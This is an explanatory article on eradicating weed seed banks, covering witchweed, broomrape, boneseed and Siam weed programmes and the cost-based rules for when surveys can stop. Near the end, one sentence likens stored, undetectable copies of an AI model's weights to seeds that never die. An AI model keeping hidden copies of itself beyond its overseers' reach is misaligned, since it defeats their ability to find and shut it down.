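A fumigant's effect is also difficult to measure in the field. In 2002 PIRSA researchers compared ten treatments, including methyl bromide, and none reduced the seed bank to less than 10 per cent of its original size. The seeds were spread so unevenly that the researchers could not tell which treatment worked best. In one block, the ground treated with the high rate of methyl bromide had more seeds than the untreated ground beside it. The researchers counted seeds with a DNA test, which could still detect dead seeds at least 48 days after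 treatment.

The longest record comes from a paddock that the programme treated with dazomet in 2004, 2006 and 2008. Soil samples from ten plots contained 2,362 seeds before the first treatment, 763 three months later and 40 in 2011. The researchers had no untreated plots for comparison, so some of the decline may have been natural. Broomrape plants came up in the paddock again after 2006, which shows that even a large reduction can leave enough seeds to restart an infestation.

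### Burning

Fire kills seeds on or near the soil surface, so its value depends on how much of the seed bank lies there. At a Siam weed infestation near Townsville, 89 per cent of the seeds were on the surface, and a single fire destroyed 72.5 per cent of those, or about 65 per cent of the whole seed bank. Only about 40 per cent of Siam weed seeds remain after each year without fire, so burning saved little more than a year.

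Fire also kills some of the plants. Williams, Douglas and colleagues (2004) found in *The mortality of Siam weed (Chromolaena odorata) caused by fire* that a fire near Tully, in Queensland's Wet Tropics, killed 52 per cent of Siam weed plants. It killed 76 per cent of plants under a metre tall but only 28 per cent of taller ones. The survivors resprouted from buds below the soil surface. They were smaller and easier to reach with herbicide after the fire, but without herbicide they could have grown back and refilled the seed bank.

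In *Effects of fire on germination and viability of bellyache bush*, Bebawi and Campbell (2002) studied another Queensland weed and likewise considered fire most useful where seeds lie on or near the surface. Burning would do little against a parasite such as witchweed, whose seeds can survive more than a metre down.

### Witchweed in the Carolinas

The American witchweed programme has used most of these methods, and for longer than any other programme described here. Nobody knows how the weed arrived, and sources differ on when it was first found. According to the WSSA article, a graduate student from India noticed it in 1955 and recognised it from the damage it did to sorghum at home. *Overview and status of the witchweed (Striga asiatica) eradication program* (Iverson, Westbrooks and colleagues, 2011) dates the first detection to July 1956, in a corn field in Columbus County, North Carolina.

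Congress funded a response to witchweed in 1957 because it feared for the country's corn. A single plant can produce 50,000 dust-like seeds, and APHIS warns that the weed could destroy nearly the whole corn crop if it became established in the Midwest. Surveyors searched for it on foot and on horseback. The programme paid bounties for sightings and penalised people who failed to report the weed. Farmers with infested fields could not grow the grass crops that witchweed feeds on.

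When witchweed eradication began in 1959, 2,4-D was the only herbicide available for corn. Paraquat followed a few years later, and several others after 1964. These chemicals stopped new seed from forming by killing both witchweed and its wild grass hosts, such as crabgrass. Ethylene later let the programme empty the seed bank as well.

Surveyors found witchweed on more than 432,000 acres (about 175,000 hectares) in 38 counties. Iverson and colleagues reported that by 2011 the programme had eliminated it from more than 99 per cent of that area. This shows that a well-funded programme can drain seed banks over a very large area, even when the weed produces many tiny seeds.

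The infested area fell from about 2,200 acres in 2007 to 1,272 in 2014 and 1,140 by the end of 2015, but progress has since nearly stopped. APHIS's *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area* (2024), a draft map from July 2024, shows 1,182 infested acres at 92 sites. In South Carolina the infested area had grown from about 130 acres to 212. Small changes may reflect more precise mapping, but there is no sign of the steady decline of earlier decades.

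Another 1,349 acres had no visible witchweed but were still being surveyed to confirm that the seed bank was empty. These and the infested acres made up the 2,530 acres that APHIS (2024) listed as regulated that month. According to APHIS's *Witchweed*, last updated in July 2025, the weed is still in seven counties and Congress continues to fund the work. In November 2025, the agency's page on the regulated area still linked to the 2024 order.

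### Why the last 1 per cent has taken so long

APHIS gives the maximum life of witchweed seed in soil as about 15 years, which can't fully explain why the weed persists after more than 60 years of the programme. If no plant had set seed since 2000, nearly all the seeds should have been dead by 2015. Either some seeds live much longer than the burial studies suggest, as in Tasker's story of the fallow field, or new seeds have kept entering the soil.

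New deposits seem the more likely cause. APHIS's *Witchweed Quarantine Regulations; Regulated Areas in North Carolina and South Carolina* (2007) added and removed regulated areas in seven counties, so surveyors were still finding infested land 50 years into the programme. An undiscovered patch can produce seed every summer. Witchweed can live on common weeds such as crabgrass, so it does not need a corn field. Besides farmland, the regulated sites include house lots and roadsides, where it is harder to grow a false host or run a tractor-mounted ethylene injector.

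Fields that the programme released from quarantine too early probably account for little of the problem. Smith and colleagues cite Eplee's finding that less than 1 per cent of the sites released in the United States were later found to contain witchweed.

The cost of searching also falls much more slowly than the infested area. In 2015 crews surveyed about 67,000 acres, nearly 60 for every acre still infested at the end of the season. In 2009, 38 per cent of the area they surveyed was land already released from quarantine. According to Plant Health Australia, the United States has spent more than $260 million on witchweed over 64 years. APHIS justifies continuing by citing the nearly 88 million acres of American corn that the programme protects, worth $49 billion in 2015.

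A figure of 99 per cent also makes the remaining work look smaller than it is, because it measures land, and the last heavily infested acre takes as long to clear as the first. With ethylene, clearing that acre could take three years or eight, and that period begins only when someone finds the site and stops all seed production there.

### Red witchweed at Mackay

Australia's programme began with the advantages of a much smaller infestation and several decades of American experience. Red witchweed turned up on a sugarcane farm near Mackay in July 2013. After two years of surveys, the Queensland authorities had found it on eight neighbouring properties and nowhere else. They eventually quarantined about 124 hectares, less than a thousandth of the area infested in the Carolinas.

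Governments and farm industry groups agreed in 2015 to share the cost of a ten-year programme. Crews removed the sugarcane and planted soybean as a false host. They also injected ethylene and sprayed weedy grasses that could act as hosts. Wherever they found a witchweed plant, they burned it and treated the soil with dazomet in case it had shed seeds. An independent review in 2019 judged eradication feasible but the schedule too short, and the programme extended the treatment period.

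Each treatment and survey adds points to a paddock's score, and the more effective ones add more. At 100 points the paddock becomes eligible for release from quarantine, but a single witchweed plant resets the score to zero. The reset makes sense because a plant shows that the seed bank still has live seeds, and the plant may have added more. The first paddocks left quarantine in June 2020, and by March 2025 the programme had released all but 2.2 hectares.

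To check the effect on the seed bank, researchers buried canisters of witchweed seed at five depths on each property in 2016 and left them exposed to the normal treatments. By March 2025 the number of viable seeds had fallen by 99.98 per cent. On average, about 40 per cent survived each year, close to the rate for soybean alone in the earlier trial. One seed in 5,000 was still viable, so a patch that began with a million seeds would still have about 200.

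The worst setback came on untreated land. In January 2024, after several years of steady decline, surveyors found a dense witchweed infestation in a paddock where they had never recorded the weed, next to a quarantined one. Crews immediately destroyed the plants, which were all immature, and treated the paddock intensively for a year, but 14 more plants appeared in February and March 2025. Frequent surveys had caught the plants before they could seed, but the seeds they grew from must have lain unnoticed in the soil throughout a decade of work next door.

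The programme had aimed to remove the last of the weed by 30 June 2025. The Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2025) instead announced another year of final eradication work and surveys to confirm that the weed was gone. On 16 June 2026, the governments and industry groups that fund the programme agreed that eradication was still feasible and worth the cost. They approved AUD 670,518 for a final phase of surveys, due to end in June 2030, according to the Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2026).

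If those surveys find nothing, Australia could become the first country to eradicate red witchweed. Smith and colleagues had described ten years of surveys after each paddock's release, following the American model. June 2030 is ten years after the first paddocks left quarantine, but only about five years after the 14 plants came up in the last paddock.

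## How programmes set the number of years a site must stay clear

Most weed programmes make the monitoring period as long as the species' maximum persistence, the longest time they assume its seeds can live in the soil. If seeds live for at most ten years and none has entered the soil for ten years, none can still be alive. Crews rarely know when the last seed fell, so they usually count from the last time anyone found a plant. If another plant appears, they restart the count.

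Panetta and colleagues describe two Australian programmes that used this rule. South Australia required 12 consecutive years without branched broomrape, and Queensland required seven without Siam weed (chromolaena). The rule is easy to apply and to explain to farmers, but it depends entirely on the figure for maximum persistence, which both programmes had to choose with very little evidence.

### Where the 12 and the 7 came from

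When the broomrape programme began, its only figure for the species was the unsourced 13 years. According to PIRSA, there was also only one long field study of any related species, which estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of crenate broomrape seeds would be viable after 12 years. The monitoring period is also 12 years, but 1 per cent of a million seeds is still 10,000.

The programme's own burial trials did not establish how long the seeds survive, because the results differed so much between sites. PIRSA's *Broomrape History* reports that by the end of the programme, its research had shown that the seeds survive for decades in the local soils. If so, 12 years was too short to guarantee an empty seed bank.

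The seven-year figure for Siam weed came from a single field study of how fast its seed bank declined. It fits the burial trial that Brooks and Setter report, but that trial used packets of only 50 seeds. If 40 per cent of the seeds remain each year, as the trial suggests, a site that starts with a million still has about 1,600 after seven years. In practice, "maximum persistence" often means the time after which researchers stopped finding live seeds.

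Queensland's field records were too short to test the seven-year rule. By 2008, less than 1 per cent of the infested area had been clear for seven years or more. Panetta and colleagues noticed an unusually high rate of reversion among sites that had reached the seventh year. There were only seven such sites, so a single reversion would have counted as 14 per cent. The researchers still took the result as a reason for caution in designing stopping rules, which determine when to end surveys and declare eradication.

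### How much a clear year proves

A monitoring period can work even if it is shorter than the life of the longest-lived seeds, because crews have a chance to find seedlings each year. Suppose a site has 20 live seeds, and each year 40 per cent of the seeds remain and one in ten produces a seedling that the crew finds. The site has about a 3 per cent chance of going seven years without a detection. If it does, the chance that any seed is still alive is about 4 per cent.

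If instead 90 per cent of the seeds remain each year and only one in 100 produces a seedling that the crew finds, a site with 20 seeds has a 23 per cent chance of going 12 years without a detection. A site that does so still has about six live seeds on average.

Broomrape is closer to the second case, because a paddock without hosts can stay clear no matter how many seeds are in the soil. Correll, the statistician who analysed the programme's data, cites the theory that the number of broomrape plants attached to roots depends on seed density multiplied by host density. Twelve years of good weed control could therefore produce 12 clear surveys that provide little information about the seed bank.

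Surveyors could also miss plants. Each spring, two-person teams covered about 7,800 paddocks, following a pattern Correll had designed to give them the best chance of finding broomrape in each one. An absent survey, one that does not find the target species, showed only that the team had seen no broomrape along its route.

### Why programmes do not simply test the soil

Testing the soil for live seeds would be a more direct check, and it might save a farmer years of quarantine. In 2003 Correll and Nick Secomb, a project officer on the broomrape programme, worked out how much soil this would take. Their calculations, published by PIRSA, start with a dense infestation of 100 plants per hectare. If each plant sheds 10,000 seeds that spread evenly, there are 100 seeds per square metre. Someone digging to a depth of 7 cm would then have to examine about 100 kg of soil to collect 100 seeds.

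With only one plant per hectare, collecting 100 seeds requires 10 tonnes of soil. If 90 per cent of the seeds on the hectare have since disappeared, about 1,000 remain, or one in every 10 square metres. PIRSA warned that finding a single seed at this density might require processing 10 tonnes of soil, but its own assumptions imply an average of about one tonne per seed, or between four and five tonnes for a 99 per cent chance that the sample contains at least one. PIRSA also noted that technicians would overlook some seeds in that much soil. Even one tonne per paddock would be impractical for a programme with hundreds of paddocks.

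A DNA test removes the need to pick out seeds by eye, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem. The version PIRSA describes could detect one broomrape seed in 200 g of soil. That works well in heavily infested ground, such as one site with 2,000 to 3,000 seeds per 400 g. But one seed per 200 g is equivalent to about 700 seeds per square metre in the top 10 cm, or seven million per hectare.

If a hectare has only 1,000 seeds, about one sample in 7,000 will contain a seed. The laboratory charged AUD 30 per sample, so a programme would spend an average of about AUD 210,000 to collect a single seed. The test could still miss that seed. It also detects DNA in dead seeds, so a positive result would not prove that the paddock was infested.

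Soil samples are much more useful where someone has mapped the exact position of a plant. Correll considered a plant whose 10,000 seeds had declined to 1,000, with half of them within a metre of where it stood. A soil core 10 cm wide would contain about 54 seeds at the plant's position, two a metre away and an average of 0.6 at 1.9 metres. Researchers can therefore use cores to follow the decline of a seed bank under a known plant, but not to show that a whole paddock is empty, because any remaining seeds may have come from a plant that nobody saw.

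### The steps to release from quarantine

The broomrape programme based quarantine on plants. Under its 2003 rules, a paddock became "provisional" after seven consecutive years without broomrape. After another five years in which no broomrape plant set seed, it became eligible for release. A farm could leave quarantine only when all its paddocks were eligible, so one badly infested paddock could keep the whole farm in quarantine.

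If plants came up in a provisional paddock, the farmer had a short time to kill them. The paddock kept its provisional status if the farmer killed them before they set seed. If any plant set seed, the paddock went back to year one.

According to PIRSA's history, managers included the seven-year step because they expected the community to lose patience with such a long programme unless people could see progress. Farmers with provisional paddocks faced fewer restrictions, which gave them some reward well before the 12 years had passed.

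Under the 2003 scheme, any plant restarted the count during the first seven years, but only new seed did during the last five. Counting from the last new seed makes biological sense because a plant that dies before seeding adds nothing to the seed bank. For example, if the last seeds fell in 2000 and live for at most 12 years, the soil should be clear in 2012 even if a crew kills a seedling in 2009. A programme that counted from the last plant would wait until 2021.

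Broomrape sets seed so soon after emerging that it is difficult to prove no seed fell. The programme planned to collect seeds from treated plants and expose them to GR24, a synthetic chemical that makes live broomrape seeds germinate. Correll calculated that if none of 100 seeds germinated, up to about 5 per cent of the rest could still be viable. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, technicians would have to test 500. Even then, a plant that had produced 10,000 seeds could have left 100 live ones.

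Both Panetta and colleagues and PIRSA's history describe a simpler and stricter rule, under which a site was released only after surveyors had found no broomrape for 12 years. Officials kept this threshold even after giving up on eradication. According to Plant Health Australia's *Branched broomrape*, properties where surveys had not detected the weed for 12 years left quarantine on 1 July 2012.

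### How often broomrape came back

In 2010 Correll used the programme's survey records from 1999 to 2009 to estimate the risk of releasing a paddock. For each survey year, he grouped the previously infested paddocks by the time since anyone had last found broomrape in them, then counted how many had it again. The table shows the results for 2006 and 2009.

| Years since last detection | Paddocks with plants again in 2006 | Paddocks with plants again in 2009 |
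|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 of 158 (28%) | 16 of 94 (17%) |
| 2 | 16 of 58 (28%) | 11 of 102 (11%) |
| 3 | 40 of 244 (16%) | 6 of 130 (5%) |
| 4 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 4 of 89 (4%) |
| 5 | 16 of 105 (15%) | 0 of 33 |
| 6 | 6 of 93 (6%) | 4 of 177 (2%) |
| 7 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 of 44 |
| 8 | No data | 1 of 82 (1%) |
| 9 | No data | 1 of 84 (1%) |
| 10 | No data | 0 of 14 |

Broomrape was less likely to return the longer a paddock had been clear, but the likelihood fell unevenly. In 2006, plants came back in four of the 20 paddocks where they had last been detected seven years earlier. Surveyors had also skipped some paddocks for a year, so some of the years counted as clear had no survey.

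Broomrape also returned to paddocks that had been clear long enough to become provisional. Between 2007 and 2009, surveyors found plants on six of 296 visits (about 2 per cent) to paddocks where the last detection was eight to ten years earlier. The lack of returns in the 14 paddocks in the ten-year group is weak evidence of safety, because even with a true risk of 19 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

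No paddock had a 12-year record, because the surveys had begun only in 1999. Correll therefore fitted a curve to each survey year's results and extended it to 12 years. The estimated 12-year risk was 0.12 per cent using the 2009 results and 1.94 per cent using the 2006 results. Correll relied on the last three survey years, which all gave a risk below 1 per cent.

The fall in risk between 2006 and 2009 may mean that the seed bank was shrinking. Correll thought so because farmers' control methods had stayed much the same. However, the risk would also have fallen if host weeds had become scarcer, which could have happened for reasons other than farmers' control methods, such as dry weather.

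Correll's figures give the risk of finding plants in a single year, but a paddock that passes its 12th survey could still have broomrape in its 13th or 15th year. Adding the estimated risks for year 12 and every later year gives a total of about 0.3 per cent with the 2009 curve and 8 per cent with the 2006 curve.

The choice of curve matters too. Panetta and colleagues used records from the same programme to estimate how long eradication would take, and the average reversion rate on their curve reaches zero after about eight years. But broomrape returned to a few paddocks after eight or nine years. Correll's curve never reaches zero, so it is better suited to judging when to release a paddock.

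Prider, Correll and Warren (2012), in *A model for risk-based assessment of Phelipanche mutelii (branched broomrape) eradication*, estimated that the weed had a 1 per cent chance of returning to a single paddock after 12 years of surveys that found no plants, and a 0.1 per cent chance after 20. Managers can use such estimates to set the number of years according to the risk they are willing to accept, instead of trying to find the age at which every seed is dead.

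### Why a small risk per paddock adds up

A 1 per cent risk may be acceptable to a farmer with one paddock, but by 2010 the programme had found 824 infested paddocks on 294 properties. If each paddock had an independent 1 per cent chance of broomrape returning, the weed would come back in about eight of them. The table applies the different risk estimates to all 824 paddocks, as if every one had completed the required clear years.

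| Estimate | Risk per paddock | Expected returns among 824 paddocks | Chance of no returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRSA, 2006 surveys, after 12 years | 1.94% | 16 | Under 0.1% |
| PIRSA, 2009 surveys, after 12 years | 0.12% | 1 | 37% |
| Prider and colleagues, after 12 years | 1% | 8 | Under 0.1% |
| Prider and colleagues, after 20 years | 0.1% | 0.8 | 44% |

Even after 20 clear years, the weed would be more likely than not to return in at least one paddock. For a 95 per cent chance that it returned in none, the risk per paddock would have to fall to about one in 16,000. That would take about 30 clear years if the risk kept falling tenfold every eight years, as it does between Prider and colleagues' two estimates.

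Only 14 paddocks were due for release in 2012, and the risk of the weed returning to at least one of them was about 1 per cent. Correll expected the combined risk to approach 10 per cent in later years, when many more paddocks would become eligible. The report advised careful monitoring of these larger groups.

The calculation treats the paddocks as independent, but a season that suits the host weeds makes broomrape more likely to appear across the whole district. This doesn't change the average number of returns, but it makes them more likely to cluster, with many in one year and none in another. A programme that judged its progress after several seasons that were poor for the host weeds could therefore be too optimistic.

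A few plants that reappear need not ruin a programme if someone finds them quickly. The greater danger is that surveys stop when a paddock leaves quarantine, so a single missed plant could start a new infestation. Panetta and colleagues point to newer stopping rules that weigh the cost of more surveys against the damage from a weed that escapes.

### Boneseed in Western Australia

A plan for boneseed (*Chrysanthemoides monilifera* subsp. *monilifera*) keeps sites under watch even after they complete the monitoring period. Boneseed is a South African shrub that invades bushland and produces up to 50,000 seeds per plant each year. In *Informing eradication feasibility*, Batchelor, Scott and Webber (2025) divide the 89 known sites in Western Australia into 68 for extirpation, nine for containment and 12 to "watch". At the watch sites, all available evidence suggests that no new seed has entered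 the soil for 15 years.

The 15-year period for boneseed includes an explicit safety margin. Previous estimates of how long its seeds survive in the soil ranged from at least three years to nine. Local experience suggested at least ten, and the researchers extended this to 15 in case some seeds lived unexpectedly long. The margin allows for some error, but they had no measurements to show that five extra years would be enough. By contrast, South Australia's 12-year rule for broomrape was a year shorter than the unsourced estimate of seed survival available when the programme began.

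The count of clear years for boneseed starts from the last fruiting plant, so finding a seedling does not restart it. This rule suits boneseed better than broomrape because boneseed does not fruit until its second year of growth, so a crew that visits every year has a good chance of pulling up new plants before they add seed to the soil.

It is often hard to tell when a site last had a fruiting plant. Several organisations had worked on boneseed over the years, and their records were patchy. Only 1,060 of the 2,050 plant records gave any information about maturity, and some consisted of little more than a position and a note such as "1 mature". Batchelor and colleagues asked 16 people and organisations that had supplied data to help interpret the gaps.

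At Manypeaks, on the south coast, records suggested that crews had removed the last mature plants in 2012, so the site would have completed its 15 years in 2027. But seedlings kept appearing, and when the researchers searched a wider area in 2021, they found large flowering plants at all four sites there. The old surveys had missed part of the infestation, so new seed had probably been entering the soil during years that seemed to count towards the 15.

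Watch sites do not need a survey every year, but Batchelor and colleagues recommend a gap of no more than two years because the plants grow so quickly. After many years of control at a site on Saunders Street, near Perth, 50 large fruiting plants and hundreds of seedlings grew during two years without surveys. The researchers estimate that this lapse wasted about nine years of work.

The surveys would take relatively little time. The plan estimates at least 1,900 hours of searching across the state in total, with the yearly figure falling from 188 hours in 2024 to 13 in 2037. This estimate excludes travel, programme management and the removal of large plants, and it assumes that crews never miss a year. When Batchelor and colleagues wrote the plan, boneseed control in Western Australia had had no dedicated funding since 2022.

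## When further searching stops being worth its cost

Each year in which surveys find no plants makes it less likely that the weed is still present, but the chance never reaches zero, because seeds can survive in the soil and surveyors can miss plants. Another survey costs money but reduces the risk of declaring eradication while the weed is still there. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) propose that managers stop when the next survey would cost more than the damage it is expected to prevent.

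Rout (2009), in *Declaring eradication of invasive species*, describes the two possible mistakes. A programme that stops too early can let the weed spread unnoticed, and one that stops too late wastes money surveying clean ground. A fixed monitoring period doesn't take into account how serious each mistake would be. Neither does a rule that managers must be 95 or 99 per cent confident that the weed is gone, because the threshold is the same for a minor garden escape as for a parasite that could ruin a grain district.

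Regan and colleagues applied their approach to bitterweed (*Helenium amarum*), a North American annual that poisons livestock. It occupied a site of more than 50 hectares in south-eastern Queensland, with smaller patches about a kilometre away, and the programme against it took 39 years. Crews stopped work four years after the weed seemed to have disappeared. Rout and McCarthy (2008) report in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* that Regan and colleagues calculated that the cheapest point to stop was after three years. Regan and colleagues therefore judged that the programme had been cautious.

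*Killing off alien invaders* (2014), a news release from McCarthy's research centre, reports that a small infestation of bitterweed turned up at the original site many years later. The Queensland Government's *Bitterweed* page asks people to report any sighting within 24 hours. One return does not prove the calculation wrong, since the method allows some risk of failure in exchange for lower costs. But three years may have been the cheapest option only because the estimates used were too optimistic.

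### A simplified version of the rule

Suppose a site's seed bank has a chance *s* of surviving each year, meaning at least one seed is still alive at the year's end. If the seed bank survives, there is a chance *e* that a plant emerges and the crew finds it. The weed then has a yearly chance *r* = *s*(1 − *e*) of surviving unnoticed, and a chance *r*ⁿ of doing so for *n* years in a row.

Let *C*ₛ be the cost of a survey and *C*ₑ the cost of wrongly declaring eradication, including the damage the weed does after it escapes. The expected cost of stopping after *n* absent surveys is

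*n* · *C*ₛ + *C*ₑ · *r*ⁿ

The first part grows by the same amount every year. The second part shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, because each survey removes a fixed share of a risk that is already smaller. The total is lowest at

*n*\* = ln(−*C*ₛ / (*C*ₑ · ln *r*)) / ln *r*

For example, a wrong declaration at a site might cost 1,000 times as much as a survey, and the seed bank might have a 75 per cent chance of surviving each year. If *e* is 0.4, then *r* is 0.45 and the best number of surveys is about eight. The eighth survey prevents expected damage worth about twice its cost, but the ninth prevents slightly less than it costs. If *e* is 0.1, *r* rises to 0.675 and the best number is about 15.

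The table gives the best whole number of absent surveys for other costs, with the same 75 per cent chance of survival.

| Cost of a wrong declaration, compared with one survey | Absent surveys if *e* = 0.4 | Absent surveys if *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 3 |
| 100 times | 6 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 8 | 15 |
| 10,000 times | 11 | 21 |

This formula illustrates the approach in simplified form. It uses the chance, calculated before the first survey, that the weed will survive and escape every search. Eight clear years rule out the outcomes in which somebody found the weed, so the chance that it is still there is 0.37 per cent in the first example, rather than 0.17 per cent. Calculating the chance this way adds one year to each answer, making them nine and 16 years.

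A constant *s* is also realistic only when very few seeds are left. If 75 per cent of seeds remain each year, a site with 1,000 seeds is almost certain to have some the next year and would still have about 100 after eight years. A site with that many seeds would seldom produce eight clear surveys in a row, unless something stopped the seeds from germinating, as the absence of hosts does for broomrape.

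Regan and colleagues used a more exact method, stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible future outcomes to find the best decision at each step. They also derived a rule of thumb whose answers came close to the exact ones.

Stopping the search when it is cheapest to do so can leave a lot of doubt about whether the species is gone. Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues (2014), in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, applied the same reasoning to foxes on Phillip Island in Victoria, where they estimated that 11 were left in mid-2012. The programme cost AUD 160,000 a year, and they put the cost of stopping too early at AUD 960,000, enough to repeat six years of work. The cheapest choice was to stop after three years without detecting a fox, with a 31 per cent chance that foxes were still there. When they raised the cost of a mistake to 100 times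 the yearly budget, the best waiting time rose to as much as nine years, by which time the chance that foxes remained was below 5 per cent.

Foxes have no dormant stage, but the fox study shows why managers need to choose carefully what to include in the cost of failure. The AUD 960,000 covered only the repeated work and left out any harm to the island's last colony of little penguins, which almost 500,000 people pay to see each year.

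### When the best number of surveys is zero

If seeds die slowly and crews rarely find the plants, *r* is close to one and another year of surveys hardly changes the risk. *n*\* reaches zero when −ln *r* equals *C*ₛ/*C*ₑ. If −ln *r* is any smaller, stopping at once is cheapest, because another year of surveys would reduce the risk too little to justify its cost.

When a wrong declaration costs 1,000 times as much as a survey, a site is worth at least one survey unless *r* is above about 0.999, meaning that the chance of the seed bank dying out or the crew finding a plant is less than about 1 in 1,000 each year. When a wrong declaration costs only twice as much, the limit is about 0.61, so the site with an *r* of 0.675 would not be worth a single survey.

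At a cost ratio of 1,000, the best wait gets longer as *r* rises, reaching 368 years at an *r* of about 0.997, then falls abruptly to zero by the time *r* reaches 0.999. No programme would plan for centuries of surveys, but the pattern shows that a short wait can be the cheapest choice either because a few surveys are enough to make it very likely that the weed has gone, or because no affordable number of surveys would make much difference.

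If the weed is probably still there when surveys end, managers should not treat the end of surveys as a sign of success. They could treat the soil, find a better way to detect the plants or try to contain the weed. If the seeds are dying but crews have almost no chance of seeing a plant, keeping the site in quarantine without surveys gives nearly the same benefit for less money. The hardest targets to eradicate are those that do not decay and show no detectable signs, as may be true of stored copies of an AI model's weights.

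### What determines the chance of finding a plant

*e* combines the chance that a seed produces a plant during the year with the chance that the crew finds that plant. In *Applying search theory to determine the feasibility of eradicating an invasive population*, Cacho, Hester and Spring (2007) calculate the second chance using search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed in the 1940s to improve the detection of military targets.

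A searcher is more likely to notice a plant underfoot than one several metres away. Search theory summarises this with the effective sweep width, *R*. It is the width of a strip along the searcher's path for which the number of plants missed inside the strip equals the number found outside it. A showy plant in short grass has a large *R*, and a small green one in dense scrub has a small *R*. If someone walks at speed *S* for *T* hours through an area *A*, the coverage is

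*c* = *S* · *T* · *R* / *A*

If the sweep width is 5 metres and the searcher walks at 1,000 metres an hour, it takes two hours to reach a coverage of one on a hectare. A searcher who wanders at random crosses some ground twice and misses other ground, and so finds a share of the plants equal to 1 − exp(−*c*), where *c* is the coverage. At a coverage of one, that share is 63 per cent. Evenly spaced parallel tracks raise it to 79 per cent. In four hours, at a coverage of two, the searcher would find 86 per cent of the plants by wandering at random and 99 per cent by following parallel tracks.

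Better searching cannot raise *e* above the chance that a plant emerges. Suppose this chance is 30 per cent, a crew searches in parallel tracks at a coverage of one, and the other figures are the same as before. Then *e* is about 0.24 and the best number of surveys is 11. Doubling the time spent on each survey raises *e* only to 0.30 and shortens the wait to nine years, but it increases the total expected cost by about 60 per cent. The extra work could still be worthwhile if a missed plant is likely to set seed, a risk the simple formula does not include.

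Cacho and colleagues also built search theory into a model of a weed population. They found that success depended critically on how easy the plant was to detect, how well the control method worked, how much labour it took and how readily the seeds germinated. In an earlier version of the model, described in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradicating an invasion* (2006), search speed, kill efficiency, germination rate and seed longevity had the most influence on the length of a programme. A plant that germinates readily is easier to eradicate in one respect, because its seed bank empties faster and seedlings reveal it sooner.

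Field trials suggest that detection rates can be low. In Alberta, Dennett and colleagues (2018) hid decoy plants in survey plots and asked volunteers to search without knowing what was there. When inconspicuous species were scarce, the volunteers detected them at most 35 per cent of the time, and sometimes not at all. The last plants left in an eradication programme are also scarce, although a crew looking for one familiar weed may do better than volunteers looking for many species.

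Detection also changes with the season. Crews are trying to eradicate orange hawkweed (*Pilosella aurantiaca*), an invasive European plant, from the Australian Alps. In *Optimal schedule for monitoring a plant incursion*, Bonneau, Hauser and colleagues used a detection rate of 47 per cent for a plant without flowers and 99 per cent for one in bloom. With a 30 per cent chance that a plant emerges, the formula gives 14 years of surveys at the lower rate and ten at the higher one.

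Waiting until the plants flower is risky because they soon shed seed, and herbicide doesn't always act in time to prevent this. Bonneau and colleagues calculated that a programme with four or fewer visits a year should make them when the plants are likely to start flowering, and should schedule any extra visits earlier in the season. Eight well-timed visits would be 99 per cent effective, whereas crews were making 12 visits to some sites.

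Hauser, Giljohann and colleagues (2022), in *A field experiment characterizing variable detection rates during plant surveys*, tested hawkweed detection directly. They buried 72 potted hawkweeds up to the rim in 16 plots on Victoria's Bogong High Plains and fitted half with artificial flowers. Members of the regular survey teams searched the plots alone. The searchers found the plants with flowers faster, but less so where other yellow flowers were common. Those who had recently surveyed for hawkweed also did better. Planners had originally relied on experts' guesses about detection rates, and an earlier experiment had shown those guesses to be too high.

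### Estimating absence from past sightings

Few programmes have the money to bury potted weeds and test their crews, but most have a record of when they found the weed. Rout and McCarthy use that record instead of separate estimates of detection and survival. Their method uses Andrew Solow's 1993 equation, which assumes that people see a species at a steady average rate until it disappears. Under that assumption, a long gap in sightings is stronger evidence of absence the more often people used to see the species.

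In its basic form, the equation starts from even odds that the species is still present. If there have been *k* sightings, the last at time *t*, the odds at the present time *T* are

(*k* − 1) / ((*T*/*t*)ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)

The table compares two weeds that surveyors last saw in year 20, one after sightings in 18 different years and the other after sightings in only six.

| Clear years since the last sighting | Chance still present, after 18 sightings | Chance still present, after 6 sightings |
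|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 71% |
| 10 | 2% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 14% |

Rout and McCarthy combined these probabilities with the costs and found that the bitterweed programme should have waited for 11 surveys without a detection, compared with three in Regan and colleagues' study. The two studies used the same data but differed because Solow's equation gave a much higher probability that the weed was still present after each clear year. The weed's return makes the longer wait look wiser, although seven more surveys might have missed it too.

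The equation assumes a steady sighting rate, which is doubtful for a weed that crews are removing. As they kill plants and the seed bank shrinks, sightings become rarer even though the weed is still there, so a long gap without sightings is weaker evidence of eradication than the equation implies. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009) compared this method with one that allows for a declining rate and found that the second generally required more surveys without a sighting.

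A sighting record also reflects how hard people looked. If a programme halves its surveys after the first few clear years, it will find fewer plants even if the weed is still there. Search theory can account for that change because it uses the hours spent searching, which a simple list of sightings leaves out.

### When the estimates are wrong

The cost of a wrong declaration is often the hardest number to estimate. A farmer can price lost grain, but the loss of a native plant has no agreed price. The formula is not very sensitive to this cost, however. In the examples above, making the damage ten times larger adds about three years if *e* is 0.4 and about six if it is 0.1.

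Managers can also work backwards from a stopping time to the cost of error that would justify it. At the site where *e* is 0.1, stopping after 12 clear years makes sense only if a wrong declaration would cost about 280 times as much as a survey. Managers who cannot estimate that cost exactly may still be confident that it would be much higher, in which case they should continue surveying.

Mistakes about detection can do more harm. Suppose managers believe *e* is 0.4 and stop after eight years, but *e* is actually 0.1. The chance that the weed has survived unnoticed is then 4.3 per cent instead of 0.17 per cent, and the expected cost equals that of 51 surveys, compared with 18 if they had stopped at the right time. If they make the opposite mistake and search for 15 years when eight would do, they waste only the cost of about five surveys. It is therefore safer to assume that crews miss more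 than they seem to.

*Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* (Rout, Thompson and McCarthy, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion using info-gap theory, a method for making decisions when the probabilities are in doubt. Managers first set the highest total cost they will accept. They then choose the number of surveys that keeps the cost below this limit even if their estimate of the chance that the weed is still present is badly wrong. In the paper's analysis, this number is never lower than the one that minimises expected cost.

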